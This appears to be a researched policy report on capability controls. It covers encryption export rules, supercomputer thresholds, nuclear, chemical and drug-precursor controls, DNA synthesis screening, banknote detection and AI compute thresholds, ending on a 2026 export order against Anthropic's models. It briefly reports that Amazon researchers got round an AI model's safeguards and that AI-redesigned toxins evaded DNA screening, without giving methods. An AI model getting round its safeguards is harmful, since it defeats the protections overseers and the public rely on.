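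Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated this survey when governments were again considering mandatory access to encrypted data. They found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Germany had overtaken Britain, with 112 products. About 44% of the foreign products were free and a third were open source, so a buyer often needed neither money nor the maker's cooperation. Some makers could also move to another country. After the anonymous developers of the disk-encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it in 2014, programmers in France, Germany and Tanzania continued it under other names.

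The foreign count was smaller in 2016, but supply may not have shrunk, because neither survey was presented as complete. Schneier and colleagues go too far when they write that the 1999 survey showed export controls had done nothing to reduce availability abroad. A product count cannot show how many people used the products, or how many products there would have been without the controls. Their argument about access rules is stronger. A terrorist who knows that American products have a back door can install a foreign one, while most customers will keep whatever came with their phones.

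### Code as speech

The export rules classified a program on a disk as a munition, but not the same program printed in a book. Two academics argued that this distinction violated the First Amendment.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption method called Snuffle. It converted a hash function, a procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint, into a way to keep messages secret. Anyone could export hash functions freely, but when Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle's source code and discuss it with other mathematicians, the State Department told him that he needed a licence. He sued in 1995.

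A federal trial judge ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion over whether to permit that expression. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way to make a computer do something. The panel limited its ruling to source code, so it did not decide whether people have a right to export a finished program.

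In September 1999 the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, and then the government changed the rules. The case went back to the trial court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such a program without a licence, but needed one for the electronic version. He lost in the trial court in 1998, when the judge held that source code was too functional to deserve much First Amendment protection. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati reversed that decision in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers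 use it to exchange ideas. The court did not strike down the export rules, but sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new regulations. It said that the government's interest in national security could still outweigh the interest in speech.

*Junger* therefore remains a precedent, while the broader appeals decision in *Bernstein* has no binding force. Neither case gave programmers a general right to export software. The lawsuits probably helped bring about the liberalization, since the White House announced it four months after the *Bernstein* panel ruled. Pressure also came from Congress, where a Senate committee had approved the PROTECT Act, a bill to promote electronic commerce, although the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records no further action on it.

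### Export keys in 2015

Software continued to support weak keys after the export rules stopped requiring them. To begin a secure connection, a browser and a website agree on a cipher, then use public-key encryption to establish a shared secret. In the 1990s the export versions limited this second step to 512-bit keys. These keys are much weaker than their length suggests, because an attacker does not have to try every possible key. With RSA, a common form of public-key encryption, an attacker can instead find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make the key. After 2000 programmers no longer needed the export options, but many left them in so that new programs could still work with old ones.

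In March 2015 a team that included researchers from the French institute INRIA and Microsoft disclosed an attack called FREAK. It worked as follows.

1. A customer's browser asks a bank's website for a strong connection.
2. An attacker on the same network intercepts the request and changes it to ask for export-grade encryption.
3. The website, which still supports the old option, replies with a 512-bit RSA key.
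4. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts the weak key although it never requested one.
5. The attacker factors the key and can then read and alter what passes between them.

The factoring took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many websites used the same temporary key for long periods, so an attacker could factor it once and reuse the result. At first, more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable. Apple's Safari and the browser on many Android phones had the error.

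Logjam, which another group disclosed in May 2015, exploited a flaw in the connection procedure itself rather than an error in the browser. The website's digital signature did not cover the choice of cipher. An attacker could therefore downgrade a connection that used the Diffie-Hellman method, in which both sides calculate a shared secret from a large prime number. After about a week of calculations for one 512-bit prime, the researchers needed about a minute to break a connection that used it. Some 82% of the vulnerable servers used that prime.

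Browser makers and website operators repaired both flaws. There is little public evidence that criminals had exploited them, so the known harm is the exposure and the work of repair. But many of the people exposed were Americans, whom the export rules were never meant to deprive of strong encryption. The 1990s estimates of lost sales could not have included this harm, because nobody knew about it.

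### What the delay was worth

Critics of the controls made two claims that seem to conflict but can both be true. The foreign-availability surveys suggested that the controls were futile, while the Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) called them the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption. A determined spy could download PGP, but millions of other people used whatever their software did by default, and the controls could affect those defaults.

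The 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that the controls may have discouraged American software companies from improving the security of general-purpose products. This mattered well beyond the United States because American software still dominated the world market. Even many Americans used Netscape's weaker version because they had to take extra steps to show they were entitled to the strong one.

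Export controls could directly benefit an intelligence agency, as they did with IBM's Lotus Notes. The export version introduced in 1996 used 64-bit keys but sent 24 bits of each key in a form that only the NSA could read. The NSA had to search for only the other 40 bits, which made its task about 17 million times easier than any other attacker's. How often the agency used this advantage is not public. Agencies tend to keep the benefits of reading messages secret, while companies have an incentive to publicize lost sales, so the public record is probably biased against the controls.

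Police also reported few problems with encryption. In 2000, the first year in which US courts had to report on encryption in wiretaps, state and local investigators encountered it in 22 wiretaps, and it never prevented them from getting the plain text. This could be because the controls had kept strong encryption out of common use, but it could also be because few suspects wanted it. Computers were still slow enough to make encryption a nuisance. Many popular websites did not encrypt ordinary browsing until more than ten years after the controls were relaxed, which suggests that cost and lack of demand explain much of the delay.

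In 1996, a National Research Council committee whose members included people from the intelligence community thought that widespread encryption was inevitable and on balance desirable. It still recommended relaxing the export controls gradually rather than ending them. On this view, a control can succeed by gaining time even though it will eventually fail. It is hard to judge how much that time is worth because the people who know what it produced cannot publish it.

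### How to define a supercomputer

A computer is harder to copy than a program. Washington could therefore hope to control the fastest ones for longer, especially while the United States and Japan made nearly all of them. From 1984 the two governments coordinated their exports of about ten named models. In 1991 they replaced the names with a speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This is the rate at which the hardware could calculate in principle, adjusted for the size of the numbers it handles. It ignores software, and says little about whether a machine suits a particular job. (AI compute thresholds count total operations rather than speed.)

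Stricter rules applied above the threshold, which the government raised repeatedly.

| Date | Threshold in MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Licences for civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | The same |
| 2001 | 85,000 | Licences for the same countries |
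| 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in eleven years between the first and last rows, doubling about every thirteen months, although the two rows refer to slightly different rules. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) also doubled the limit for a group of lower-risk countries, from 10,000 to 20,000.

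The government kept raising the threshold because ordinary machines kept reaching it. By the early 1990s, the law treated makers of office workstations as supercomputer companies. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete, though it did not represent the main panel's views. McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. By this measure, they ran at no less than four times the 1994 threshold for a supercomputer.

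In 2006 the government changed how it measured performance as well as the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which multiplies a processor's calculations per second by 0.9 for vector processors, the kind in traditional supercomputers, or by 0.3 for others. A hundred ordinary processors, each doing four calculations per cycle at three billion cycles a second, reach 1.2 trillion calculations a second but count as only 0.36 trillion. The weighting lets companies sell large numbers of ordinary processors but still restricts specialized machines. AMD (2026) published these scores for its server processors in April, so the measure is still in use.

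### Between the available and the dangerous

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments, was the most careful attempt to choose a threshold. It starts from three premises. First, some problem of great importance to national security must require a fast computer. Second, some hostile country must be able to use the answer, since a design for an advanced fighter is of little use to a country that cannot build one. Third, the computers must have features that make them possible to control. If the first two premises are false, the policy has no purpose, and if the third is false, it cannot work.

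A useful threshold can be no lower than the speed of the fastest machine that hostile countries can make themselves or acquire despite the controls. To estimate what they could acquire, Goodman and colleagues considered a machine's size, age and price, the number sold, the use of independent dealers, and how easily a customer could upgrade it. A company that can keep track of a dozen enormous machines serviced only by its own engineers cannot keep track of thousands of cabinets that dealers sell and customers resell. A buyer could also get a small version below the threshold for a few hundred thousand dollars or less and later add more processors himself. The study assumed that such models escaped control about two years after their launch.

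The upper limit for a threshold is the lowest speed needed by any dangerous application that uncontrollable machines cannot already run. Goodman and colleagues found one group of these applications at 7,000–8,000 MTOPS, including designing underwater acoustic sensors and processing certain radar images. A second group, at 10,000–15,000 MTOPS, included military weather forecasting and simulating nuclear blasts by countries that had test data. For each group, a threshold could work between the study's estimates of uncontrollable speed and the lowest speed in the group.

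| Year | Fastest uncontrollable machine | Room below 7,000 | Room below 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 2,800 | 5,800 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 2,200 | 5,200 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | None | 2,400 |

In 1995 a threshold of 3,000 would have burdened companies without stopping determined buyers, while a threshold of 9,000 would have needlessly left the first group of applications unprotected. Thresholds of 5,000 and 7,000 would have protected almost the same applications, but 7,000 would have burdened fewer sales and lasted longer. By 1997 even 7,000 was too low, but regulators could have raised the threshold to 10,000 and still protected the second group. The study projected that uncontrollable machines would pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, after which controls could no longer protect that group either.

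A fixed threshold eventually restricts only sales that no longer matter, so raising it is not necessarily a concession to industry. Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least once a year, and observed that governments tended to postpone reviews until exporters put them under heavy pressure. Some dangerous applications remained out of reach. Processing the signals from a new kind of towed sonar array would require at least 120,000 MTOPS, and machines made of many linked processors did this work very inefficiently.

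The weakest part of the framework is the assumption that one number can describe a computer. A buyer could get a great deal of speed by linking ordinary machines that were each below the threshold. Goodman and colleagues estimated that about two-thirds of the military research and development programmes they examined could run adequately on such clusters. They also thought that code-breaking could no longer justify the controls, because widely available computers were good enough for it. Their sequel, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded in 1998 that the controls were still viable but much weaker, and that few applications met all three premises strongly.

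### Did the computer controls work?

Goodman and colleagues found few examples of communist countries secretly acquiring Western supercomputers during the Cold War, and called the export control policy effective beyond reasonable expectations. This is evidence that the controls kept the machines out, but it does not show how much they slowed Soviet weapons development.

Export controls can encourage a country to develop substitutes, as they did in India. The United States let India install a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting in 1986, but under safeguards that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Partly out of frustration with such conditions, Indian institutes began building their own machines from commercially available processors. India introduced the Param 8600 in 1992 and within a few years had installed more than 30 Param systems, some of them in Canada, Germany and Russia.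 India had become a supplier without having an advanced chip industry, although its machines were slower than the best American ones.

The federal audit office, GAO, was less convinced that control had become impossible. Its *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the Stanford study for offering no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000–5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. For example, the study had not calculated what control would cost, and its estimates of how many machines companies could track ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO also found that Russia, China and similar countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign companies without restrictions. The main rivals to American manufacturers were in Japan, Germany and Britain, which had similar controls.

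The two reports conflict less than they appear to. Goodman and colleagues were mainly concerned with American machines escaping control through dealers and resale, while GAO looked for foreign manufacturers that could supply equivalents. A computer can have no foreign equivalent and still be hard to track. But GAO was right that the government had relaxed the rules without evidence it should have had. Nobody had assessed how hostile countries would use the computers, and officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers in Russia and China at 2,000 MTOPS, which their own study had found far too low to enforce.

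After the 1996 changes, computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. GAO noted that inspections after delivery could confirm a computer's location but not how it was being used, and that China had refused some inspections.

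The Energy Department made the missing assessment for nuclear weapons in June 1998, more than two years after the rules changed. It concluded that the value of a fast computer depended on the complexity of the weapon and above all on data from earlier nuclear tests. China stood to gain the most, particularly if a treaty banned further tests. After their own tests that May, India and Pakistan could make better use of computers rated between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. A country building a simple first bomb could manage with a personal computer.

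## Where have capability controls worked?

Nuclear controls have lasted much longer than the limits on encryption keys and computer speed because the materials for a bomb are physically hard to produce. A country that can design a simple atomic bomb on a personal computer still needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium to build it. The usual benchmark for the amount needed is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, so a weapons programme needs a large plant to raise the share to roughly 90%. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and separating it from spent fuel means handling intensely radioactive material behind thick shielding.

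### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and open their nuclear material to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. Each government declares what material it has, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras so they can tell whether anyone has moved it between visits. In 2025, inspectors verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

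Inspectors aim to detect a diversion of nuclear material in good time and to deter governments by the risk of early detection, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. They cannot stop a government from taking the material. Safeguards therefore work partly by deterrence, as in Becker's account of crime, and that deterrence comes mostly from a high probability of being caught.

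In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but nine have them today. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* that no country has produced them while subject to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) and its safeguards, and that only North Korea has withdrawn. The treaty's effect is harder to measure because countries that do not want a bomb are the most likely to sign. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites a summary of 13 quantitative studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Alliances with a nuclear power and the cost of a weapons programme may explain much of the restraint.

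The inspectors' worst failure was in Iraq, which pursued a secret weapons programme while they checked only the material it had declared. They discovered the programme after the Gulf War of 1991. The Additional Protocol of 1997, which countries adopt voluntarily, gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For another 92 states with comprehensive agreements, it could reach that conclusion only for declared material.

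Iran shows how much capability controls depend on inspectors' access. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so the treaty did not forbid Iran to build them under inspection. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs after further enrichment. In July 2025, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the agency aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. Yet inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites in September 2026, according to tportal's *Nestao iranski uranij dovoljan za deset nuklearnih bombi*, a Croatian summary of a Reuters report. By then, they had lost track of the ten bombs' worth of uranium for more than a year.

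### Chemical weapons

Chemicals are harder to control because industry needs so many of them. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore defines chemical weapons by purpose. Under its general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore lawfully hold chlorine that would be a weapon in an artillery shell. The quantity held gives inspectors some evidence of intent, since a small laboratory is unlikely to need fifty tonnes of thiodiglycol for a permitted purpose.

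Nobody could investigate the purpose of every drum of chemicals, so the convention also lists particular substances in three schedules, with looser rules for those in greater legitimate demand. Schedule 1 includes the nerve agents sarin and VX, which have almost no peaceful use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, and Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which factories use in large amounts to make plastics. Companies can continue to make Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, but those that handle more than set quantities must report it and may have to admit inspectors.

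The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention are capability controls. The general purpose criterion is closer to a tool offence, because the holder's intent can make an ordinary substance illegal. It also covers unlisted poisons. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the agent was not on any schedule, but using it as a weapon already violated the convention. The member states added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 the following year.

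In July 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, confirmed that member states had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. The convention was only part of the reason, because the United States and the Soviet Union, which owned most of the weapons, had agreed in 1990 to destroy the bulk of them. But the convention gave other countries a way to check that they did.

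Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. The use of sarin suggests that Syria had hidden part of its programme or rebuilt it. Better inspection would not solve the problem of chlorine, because industry makes tens of millions of tonnes a year and no country could do without it. The convention therefore controls chlorine almost entirely by prohibiting conduct, namely its use as a weapon, and a government that breaks the prohibition is hard to punish.

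### Methamphetamine ingredients

The best measurement of the effects of a sudden control on materials comes from the illegal drug trade. Methamphetamine is easy to make from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, but making those two chemicals takes a complex industrial process, so few plants produce them. A 1993 US law made distributors of ephedrine tablets follow federal record-keeping rules and let the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that had apparently been providing more than half of the ingredients for the country's methamphetamine.

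The shutdown was large and abrupt and had a known date, so *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) could use it as a natural experiment, comparing prices, purity, hospital records and arrests before and after.

| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | From 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
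| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Down 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Down 35% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

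The price increase is the least certain of these results. *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (Reuter and Caulkins, 2003) reviewed an earlier study of the same measures and found no price increase in the White House drug office's figures for 1995. Quarterly averages could easily blur a spike that lasted less than four months, although a tripling should leave some trace. Other evidence in the paper does fit a real shortage. National emergency-room reports that mentioned methamphetamine fell by 31% in the year after the shutdown, while those for other drugs rose by 6%.

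Reuter and Caulkins also warned against judging such a policy by its peak effect, because the benefit depends on how long the effect lasts. If admissions fall by half at once and then return to normal at a steady rate over 18 months, the total reduction equals four and a half months of ordinary admissions. That is a considerable benefit from closing two companies, but it might not justify a permanent rule that burdens honest buyers every year.

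Later controls imposed such a burden. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes how methamphetamine producers responded to each federal law by switching to products it didn't cover. They turned to tablets after Congress regulated bulk powder in 1988, and to cold medicines, some of which stayed exempt if they came in blister packs, after it regulated tablets. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of these cold medicines. Shops had to limit purchases and keep the packets out of customers' reach, and most states required customers to show identification.

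Because the states acted on different dates, the researchers could compare those that had restricted sales with those that had not yet. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. They had no detectable effect on price or consumption, probably because users switched to supplies from elsewhere, including Mexico. The laws still did some good, since fewer laboratories meant fewer toxic dumps. When Mexico also restricted the ingredients and production there fell in 2007 and 2008, production in the United States rose to compensate, according to the Department of Justice.

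### DNA synthesis

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA over the internet, and the genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses are public. In 2017 Canadian researchers revealed that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for around $100,000. The companies that make the DNA are therefore well placed to check orders. Screening software compares each order with databases of "sequences of concern", such as genes from regulated viruses and toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist examines the sequence, and the company asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. Legitimate customers, such as vaccine laboratories, should still get their orders.

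*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces US policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of federal funding, which an executive order overturned in May 2025. The White House science office (OSTP) had set that condition in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Researchers with federal life-science grants were to buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from companies that screened. Companies also had to keep records and report suspicious orders to the FBI, according to a forum summary, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*. The rule did not apply to anyone who paid with private money.

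The 2025 order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. Legis1 (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether they had done so. In September 2026 the government's own page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, still listed a new version as pending. A broader definition of sequences of concern was due in October 2026. In June 2026 a large group of scientists, technologists and former officials asked lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory (GEN, *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025, but the draft will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states agree on it.

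Even a mandatory rule would need better checks than the American framework had. Companies vouched for their own compliance. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, called for independent audits and test orders. MIT researchers had shown the need for such checks by sending 38 companies disguised and split-up orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, with the FBI's approval. Of the 38 companies, 36 shipped the DNA. A customer can spread an order over several companies so that none sees the whole design.

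AI creates another gap in screening because it can change a protein's sequence while preserving its harmful function. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins had got past several screening programs. Updated programs caught most, but not all, of the variants most likely to work. Benchtop machines pose another problem because the 2024 framework, according to the Center for Health Security, asked manufacturers to build screening into them, so the check must keep working in a customer's own laboratory.

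There is no good measure of how many attacks screening has prevented. Bioterrorism is so rare that the absence of an attack with synthetic DNA is little evidence that screening works. The main argument for screening is that it barely burdens honest customers, since few of them order DNA resembling that of a dangerous pathogen such as smallpox.

### Banknotes in image editors

Photoshop and colour copiers are general-purpose tools, but banknote detection blocks one misuse of them with little effect on honest users. In the early 1990s the central banks of the G10 countries began to worry about colour copiers and scanners. They formed the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which now has 36 members. It addressed the problem by changing the banknotes as well as the machines.

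As Currency News explains, the central banks hide a digital watermark in the artwork of the note, and a scan of the note carries the watermark too. When software or a copier that contains the detector finds the watermark, it stops the job and alerts the user. Many copiers also look for a pattern of small circles printed on the notes. The detector only has to recognize a mark put there for that purpose, so it does not have to determine whether the user is a forger.

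Adobe included the detector in Photoshop CS. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reported that the central banks had approached the industry for help and supplied the code free of charge. The Federal Reserve would not disclose how many companies used it. Manufacturers had other reasons to agree. The feature cost them little, hardly any paying customer needed to edit a high-quality scan of a banknote, and no company wanted its product to be known as the one forgers preferred. They also did not have to devise a test for misuse, although they had to accept code that the central banks would not explain to them.

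The banknote detector in image-editing software may block a few honest users. American law allows a one-sided colour picture of a banknote if it is less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the real size. The final printed size is unknown when the detector runs, so it may block a legal poster. Forgers can avoid it by using an older program or an open-source editor without the detector, and professionals often work with printing presses. No public study separates the detector's effect on counterfeiting from that of holograms, special paper and police work. It probably does most to discourage casual forgers with a scanner and a good printer. The method also works only if someone has marked the genuine article first, so it does not extend to forgery in general.

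### What the successes have in common

Five conditions recur in these cases. The harmful use needs a scarce input, few suppliers provide it, legitimate users have little need for what the rule restricts, inspectors can recognize the target without having to determine anyone's intent, and the relevant countries cooperate. The table adds chlorine and the later controls on cold medicines as comparisons. Its scores are judgements, and some are debatable.

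| Case | Scarce input | Few suppliers | Little legitimate demand | Recognizable target | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade nuclear material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Schedule 1 chemicals | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chlorine as a weapon | No | No | No | Only in use | Yes |
| Methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
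| Cold medicines, 2004–2006 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Dangerous synthetic DNA | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Banknote images | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These cases cannot prove which conditions are necessary, because there are only a few and they were chosen largely because the controls seemed to work. The two methamphetamine rows are the most useful comparison, since the drug and its ingredients were the same. In 1995 the DEA caused a national shortage by closing two companies. Ten years later the states had to supervise thousands of shops and everyone who bought cold medicine from them, and producers elsewhere replaced the lost supply. Even the 1995 success was brief, because new suppliers could replace the old ones. Nuclear controls have lasted longer partly because a new supplier needs an enrichment plant or a reactor, which takes years to build and is difficult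 to hide.

Banknote detection shows that a control can work without scarcity if its target is easy to recognize and almost nobody has a good reason to want it. It can also tolerate more failures than the other controls in the table, since a forged note that gets through costs somebody a few dollars and police can seize the rest. A control on weapons-grade uranium has to be far more reliable. Synthetic DNA falls between the two because one failure could be catastrophic, as with uranium, but a growing number of places can make it. If benchtop machines become common, governments will have to enforce screening in thousands of laboratories rather than at a limited number of companies.

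## How have governments and developers restricted frontier AI capabilities?

Only a few companies can afford to train frontier AI models, which meets one condition for a workable control. But nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists, so legislators who want to impose duties before then need something else to measure. Most have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

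### Compute thresholds

A developer can estimate this number in advance. For most language models it is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

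That is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, the protection of the parameters and the results of safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
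| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Applies to new models since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | A public report at release, and reports of critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | Applies since January 2026 |

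None of these rules bans a model for exceeding a threshold. European law lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and lets the Commission impose the same duties on a capable model below it. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which makes the European law the strictest of the three. California cannot block a release, but it can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that violates its own safety framework.

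Training compute is only a rough guide to capability, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's total, yet V3 did better on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. A threshold of 10^25 operations covers Llama 3.1 but not V3. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. At a halving every eight months, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in two years.

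Training compute also doesn't account for the reasoning a model does when it answers, or for the model's safeguards. Any compute threshold would treat Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 alike, for example, because they differ only in their safeguards. Legislators still rely on compute because developers know how much they will use before training ends, and because reaching the threshold costs too much for small firms and most universities to be affected. Compute thresholds work tolerably well for choosing which developers to question, but much less well for deciding what to forbid.

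### The rule on model weights

In January 2025 the US government tried to go beyond reporting. The Commerce Department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. The rule also added entry 4E091 to the export list, covering the weights (trained parameters) of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that the rule exempted open-weight models because nobody can contain their distribution after publication.

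The entry on model weights had almost no practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested, mostly about chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records that BIS did not formally remove the entry from the export list until November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement.

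Even if the rule had been enforced, it would have covered only transfers of model weights, while most people use frontier models through remote access. In June 2026 the government tried to control remote access directly.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. It had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and received approval to release it, according to a person close to the company quoted in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for examining the most advanced models for up to a month before release, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported.

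Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and officials learned of it through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. On Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in the Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence, until further notice, to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for a breach.

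In export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco even if she worked for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody that evening. More time might not have solved the problem, because many businesses use the models through programs that send requests automatically. The National Law Review warned that a foreign employee could use a controlled model through a sales platform or a coding tool without logging in to Claude.

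### Whether access is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell a company that a particular export now needs a licence. The government had regularly sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 provision before.

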